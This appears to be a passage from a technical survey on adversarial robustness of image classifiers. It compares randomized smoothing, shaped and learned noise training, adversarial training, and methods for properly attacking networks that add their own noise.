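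Another way to save time is to calculate the vote instead of sampling it. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces the network near each picture with a linear approximation and works out how noise would spread through it. This makes certification nearly ten times faster, and the reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3 is 76.1%, compared with 29.2% for sampling with uniform noise. The 76.1% may not be guaranteed in the way the 29.2% is, because the proof of the certified radius needs a true lower bound on p, and a linear approximation does not provide one by itself. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that such approximations fail for ordinary image encoders after changes far smaller than the noise used in smoothing.

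Adversarial training still has higher reported accuracy at the same L2 radius, but without a guarantee. The table compares the best certified accuracy of the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers described here with the accuracy of MadryLab's adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks under PGD.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy, smoothing | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81% | 82.3% |
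| 0.5 | 65.5% | 70.2% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 52.7% |

The current RobustBench leader widens the gap at 0.5 to about 22 points and is also more accurate than the diffusion denoiser on clean pictures.

Part of this gap comes from how researchers measure the two kinds of accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the share of pictures that are safe, while certified accuracy is a lower limit, because the proof assumes the worst base classifier that fits the votes. A smoothed classifier may therefore withstand many perturbations beyond its certified radius. At a radius of 0.25, the two limits are about one percentage point apart, although they come from different networks.

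## Shaped noise and attacks of other shapes

Gaussian noise has the same strength in every direction, so almost none of its length lies along the directions an attacker uses. Noise concentrated in those directions could have the same effect at a much smaller size. For a linear score with gradient g, the change caused by noise has variance gᵀCg, where C is the noise's covariance matrix, which describes how much each value varies and how values vary together. If the noise has total variance T spread evenly over all d directions, the score's variance is T‖g‖²/d. If the same total is spread evenly over only m directions, which contain a share s of the gradient's squared length, the score's variance is sT‖g‖²/m.

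The 200 most curved directions that Fawzi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 contained 41% of the squared length of one network's adversarial perturbations. If they contain the same share of the gradient, noise confined to them would shift the score about 2.5 times as far as ordinary Gaussian noise of equal length. But the directions attackers use can also carry information about the class, as the relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues showed, so strong noise there may hide information the network needs.

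### Noise shaped by a network's own responses

Preble and colleagues shaped the noise inside their Fashion-MNIST network. They ran clean and altered versions of the training pictures through the trained network and computed the covariance of the differences in the second convolutional layer's activations. They then added Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer, froze the weights up to that point and retrained the later layers on clean pictures.

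Two other kinds of noise served as comparisons. One had a separate strength for each unit but no correlation between units, and the other had the same strength for every unit. All three kinds had the same total variance. The table gives accuracy, averaged over ten runs, when attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.16, or 41 grey levels. The covariance came from the same attack that was used in the test.

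| Attack | Full covariance | Separate strengths | Equal strengths | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD (PGD with automatic step sizes) | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| One gradient step | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square attack (uses only the network's outputs) | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

The shape of the noise mattered much less in the first layer than in the second. Under AutoPGD with a limit of 0.1, noise in the first layer gave 49% accuracy with full covariance, 56% with separate strengths and 50% with equal strengths. Noise in the second layer gave 54%, 37% and 26%, respectively.

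Preble and colleagues found that the covariance could also come from the network's responses to plain Gaussian noise on the pictures. Under AutoPGD at a limit of 0.04, accuracy was 69% with this covariance and 72% with one taken from AutoPGD itself. At a limit of 0.18, the covariance from Gaussian noise did better, with 33% compared to 25%. It was less effective against the Square attack.

A short calculation suggests why. A small change δ to the pixels changes the layer's activations by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixel values. Gaussian pixel noise with standard deviation σ then produces activation changes with covariance σ²JJᵀ. Adding noise with that covariance inside the layer is roughly the same as adding ordinary noise to the picture, except that the same covariance is used for every picture, whereas J varies from picture to picture.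 Noise of equal strength in every unit pushes the activations in directions that hardly any change to the pixels could produce, which may be why it did worse in the second layer. If this explanation is right, the useful shape comes mostly from the network's early layers and only partly from the attack.

Plain Gaussian noise on the picture competes well with shaped noise against all but the strongest attacks. Combining Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 (64 grey levels) on the picture with shaped noise in the second layer worked better than either alone, particularly against strong attacks. But once the pictures were noisy, the shape of the second-layer noise mattered less, and it clearly helped only against strong PGD and AutoPGD attacks. Adversarial training did better than shaped noise, with 74% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.1, compared with 57%.

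Preble and colleagues also tested a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, adding noise after its first block. At the best noise strength for each of two attack sizes, full-covariance noise again gave significantly higher accuracy than the simpler kinds, though they trained only four networks per setting.

The experiments began from a hypothesis about the brain, which holds that the best noise varies most in directions that don't matter for the task and least across the decision boundary. A covariance taken from attacks is unlikely to have that shape, because attacks push activations across the boundary. Stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean pictures, which Preble and colleagues take as a sign that they had not found the ideal shape.

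### Noise learned during training

The trainer can also use an optimiser to select the noise. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained a small generator network to turn random numbers into the noise that raised a classifier's loss the most at a fixed L2 norm. The generator applied the same rule to each pixel separately, without receiving the image as input. It could therefore control the distribution of the pixel changes, such as many moderate changes or a few extreme ones, but not their arrangement.

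They trained the generator and an ImageNet ResNet-50 in alternation. In each batch, half of the images were clean, 30% had noise from the current generator, and 20% had noise from earlier versions, to keep the classifier robust to that earlier noise. At regular intervals, they replaced the generator with a new one trained from scratch. For comparison, they fine-tuned another ResNet-50 on batches in which half of the images were clean and half had Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5.

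The second and third columns of the table give the median L2 norm at which each kind of noise changed the network's answer. The last two columns give accuracy under computed attacks.

| Training | Gaussian noise needed | Learned noise needed | Clean accuracy | L2 attack, norm 0.12 | L∞ attack, limit 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 15.7 | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.8 | 31.8 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
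| Learned noise | 136.7 | 95.4 | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial (L∞) | – | – | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Learned noise fooled the ordinary network at well under half the length of Gaussian noise, and training on learned noise made the network tolerate six times as much of it. But this training raised accuracy under the computed attacks by only about one percentage point more than training on Gaussian noise did. The best noise the generator found was about 130 times as long as the L2 attack. Most of the attacker's advantage comes from arranging the changes to suit the network and the picture, which the generator could not do.

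The gain from Gaussian noise is also small, given how much stronger the noise is than the attack. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50, with σ = 0.25, had a certified accuracy of 49% at a norm of 0.5. That is about four times the norm at which this noise-trained network scored 49%. The smoothed classifier's vote probably accounts for much of the difference, but the training also differed. A network trained on equal numbers of clean and noisy pictures can learn to handle them separately, and may stay sensitive to small changes in clean ones.

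*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes noise that depends on the picture. Its starting point is that adversarial training is itself a kind of noise training. The average loss over any distribution of perturbations cannot exceed the largest loss, but it can get arbitrarily close if the distribution is concentrated tightly enough around the worst perturbation. Minimising the worst-case loss is therefore the same as minimising the average loss under the most damaging noise distribution, if that distribution can differ for each picture.

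Under a mild condition on the loss, the solution gives each permitted perturbation δ a probability density of

max(0, (ℓ(δ) − μ)/γ)

where ℓ(δ) is the loss at the perturbed picture and μ and γ are constants for that picture. As γ approaches zero, only the worst perturbations keep any probability, as in adversarial training. With μ = 0, the density is proportional to the loss, so every perturbation remains possible but damaging ones are more likely.

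The second case is much closer to random noise than it may appear. If the loss over uniformly random perturbations has mean a and variance v, sampling perturbations in proportion to their loss gives a mean loss of a + v/a. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean rises only to 0.52. In high dimensions, damaging perturbations are so rare that weighting them by their loss hardly makes them more common.

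The algorithm in the thesis is based on the version with μ = 0, but in practice it is similar to adversarial training. It runs about ten steps of PGD from the clean picture, adding random noise to the gradient at each step. Ten steps are unlikely to spread the perturbations as widely as the formula requires. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, Robey reports 51.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 82.1% on clean pictures, compared with 48.1% and 83.8% for ordinary PGD training.

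The noise may not account for all of the 3.6-point gain. The method also adjusts the weight on clean pictures automatically during training, and with fixed weights its best accuracy under attack was 49.5%. The random term may matter more when little computation is available for training. With a single step per picture, the method reached 39.0% accuracy under attack and PGD training reached 23.7%, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

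In theory, learned noise is a middle ground between Gaussian noise and adversarial training. But of the two versions tested, the one that does not depend on the picture protects about as well as Gaussian noise, and the one computed from the gradient at each picture protects about as well as adversarial training.

### Attacking a network that adds its own noise

A network that adds noise when it classifies pictures is harder to test. An attacker who computes one gradient gets the gradient for one draw of the noise, but the network uses a different draw when it classifies the altered picture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how much this can distort an evaluation.

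Suppose each noisy gradient is the true average gradient plus a random error r times as long, at right angles to it. Averaging k independent gradients shortens the error by a factor of √k, so the cosine between the attacker's step and the average gradient is

1/√(1 + r²/k)

With r = 10, the cosine is 0.10 for one gradient, 0.30 for an average of ten and 0.71 for an average of a hundred. An attack that uses a single noisy gradient therefore has only a tenth of the possible effect per unit of length, which makes the network look far more robust than it is. PGD with fresh noise at every step partly averages out the noise, so one-step tests overstate robustness the most.

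Expectation over transformation corrects this by averaging the gradients over many draws of the noise at each step. Athalye and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 defence that randomly switches off units, which its developers had tested with only one gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step and fixing a numerical problem reduced the defence's accuracy to 9% at an L∞ limit of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031. Another defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet pictures. Its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. The averaged attack reduced accuracy to zero, even when it had to fool the network ten times out of ten to count as a success.

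In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Dziedzic and Krishnan compared many noise defences against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. They first attacked ordinary networks, then added noise to the resulting adversarial pictures. This raised accuracy from zero to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Gaussian noise, uniform noise, compression and coarser colours all worked about equally well when they changed the picture by a similar L2 distance, so the size of the disturbance mattered more than its shape.

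The protection weakened when the attacker expected some kind of disturbance. Against a CIFAR-10 network defended by Gaussian noise, an attack prepared for Gaussian noise reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 51.5%, and one prepared for Laplace noise reduced it to 23.8%. The attacker did not need to know which noise the defender used, and with unlimited steps could reduce accuracy to zero.

Training with the noise made a large difference. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the most robust noise defence was RobustNet, an earlier design that adds noise before every convolutional layer in both training and testing. Adding noise to all the layers worked better than adding it to only the first layer or only the later ones. Averaging ten gradients per attack step lowered RobustNet's accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and averaging more gradients had little further effect. They concluded that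 the noise still hid part of the gradient from the attacker, so the measured accuracy may overstate RobustNet's robustness.

Attacks that use no gradients are also an unreliable check here. The Boundary attack starts from a misclassified picture and moves it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. RobustNet still misclassified only about 20% of the starting pictures when the attack reused them, because the network had drawn new noise.

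Preble and colleagues do not report testing their 2026 results by averaging gradients over the noise. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, including one-step attacks that beat repeated ones and attacks without gradients that beat attacks with them. Neither of these appeared in the Fashion-MNIST experiments, where PGD did more damage than a single step, and the Square attack, which uses no gradients, did the least. But the Square attack depends on comparing the network's outputs from one try to the next, which the noise also disrupts.

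According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), checks of this kind are now required in research on randomised defences. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that a defence can pass all five checks and still seem robust only because its gradients are hidden. The accuracies for shaped noise are therefore best read as upper limits, and the 33% under AutoPGD could fall considerably. The gains that Rusak and colleagues report for noise-trained networks are smaller but easier to trust, because those networks avoid this problem by adding no noise when they classify a picture.

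### L∞ attacks

Gaussian training should help against an L∞ attack only if the largest L2 norm the attack allows, ε√d, is not much larger than σ. Rusak and colleagues used an L∞ limit of 0.001 on ImageNet, which lets each pixel value change by a quarter of a grey level and allows an L2 norm of up to about 0.4. Noise training with σ = 0.5 raised accuracy under this attack by 10 points, but adversarial training raised it by 40.

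On MNIST, their noise-trained network was 73.6% accurate under attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.1, compared with 55.8% for an ordinary network. Under L2 attacks of norm 1.5, the noise-trained network was 89.2% accurate and the ordinary one 73.2%. An L∞ limit of 0.1 allows an L2 norm of up to 2.8, between five and six times their best σ of about 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues had found no real benefit at an L∞ limit of 0.25, which allows an L2 norm of up to 7, but they also trained on weaker noise.

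Which defence works better can depend on the norm the attack uses. Dziedzic and Krishnan compared RobustNet with a network adversarially trained at an L∞ limit of 8/255, using CIFAR-10 and a dataset of photographed house numbers. The adversarially trained network did better against L∞ PGD, while RobustNet did better against the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. In one setting, fooling RobustNet took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.63, compared with 0.57 for the adversarially trained network. The attacks accounted for RobustNet's noise, but some of its lead may still come from hidden gradients. Combining the two methods worked better against both attacks than adversarial training alone.

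### Corruptions the network has not seen

Noise training helps with more kinds of everyday distortion than earlier results suggested. Rusak and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on 15 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. The network in the last column is another ResNet-50, adversarially trained against L∞ attacks.

| Test pictures | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | Adversarial |
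|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distortions | 39.2% | 49.4% | 51.1% | 29.1% |
| All except added noise | 42.3% | 47.1% | 47.7% | 32.0% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% | 47% | 21% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% | 62% | 56% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | 44% | 6% |
| Reduced contrast | 39% | 39% | 43% | 8% |

Gaussian training improved the average by almost five points even when the noisy test pictures were excluded. The large losses on fog and contrast that Ford and colleagues reported nearly disappeared. Accuracy on Gaussian noise still rose from 29% to 58% when the test files were JPEG-compressed. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a finished network and kept half of each batch clean, whereas Ford and colleagues trained from scratch with noise on every picture. With the same network design and maximum σ (0.4), fine-tuning improved the average over all distortions by 7.9 points and training from scratch improved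 it by 3.9.

On MNIST, noise training raised accuracy in fog from 50% to 91%, so training on noise does not always reduce accuracy in fog. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on blurred pictures and on pictures with random black and white pixels. They tested each network only on clean pictures and on the distortion it was trained on, so their results do not show whether the benefit extends to new distortions.

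### Rotations, shifts and patches

Noise training does little against changes that move the object. On the MNIST test set of distorted digits, it changed accuracy on shifted digits from 57% to 56% and on rotated ones from 92% to 93%. A shift that looks small can have a very large L2 norm. If moving a digit turns 100 pixels from black to white or from white to black, the change has a norm of 10, which is 20σ when σ is 0.5. Gaussian noise almost never moves a picture that far in any one direction.

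Shaped noise helped in experiments by Preble and colleagues, but mainly when they took its shape from the same kind of distortion they were testing. On rotated Fashion-MNIST pictures, accuracy was 28% without noise, 30% with noise of equal strength in every unit and 63% with noise whose covariance came from rotated pictures. When they instead covered 36% of each picture with a black square at a random position, the corresponding accuracies were 46%, 44% and 78%. Covariances from other distortions gave little or no protection in most cases, so the trainer would need to know in advance which distortion to expect.

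The black square is a much easier test than an adversarial patch, whose contents an attacker optimises to fool the network. Neither Preble and colleagues nor Rusak and colleagues tried such a patch on their noise-trained networks. Gaussian training would probably not help much, because even a small patch can have a large L2 norm. Changing a 5 by 5 patch of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.5 in each of its 75 values gives an L2 norm of 4.3, far beyond the largest radius at which smoothing certified many CIFAR-10 pictures. The obstacle is this large norm rather than the visible pattern. A perturbation made of hidden words can have a small enough L2 norm for noise training to help.

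Training on a particular pattern can protect against related ones. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over ImageNet pictures. Six people recognised more than 93% of the objects at every pattern strength, while several networks often became much less accurate even at the weakest. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 networks for three epochs with patterns on half the training pictures made them more robust to patterns with a new structure, but not to patterns in new colours.
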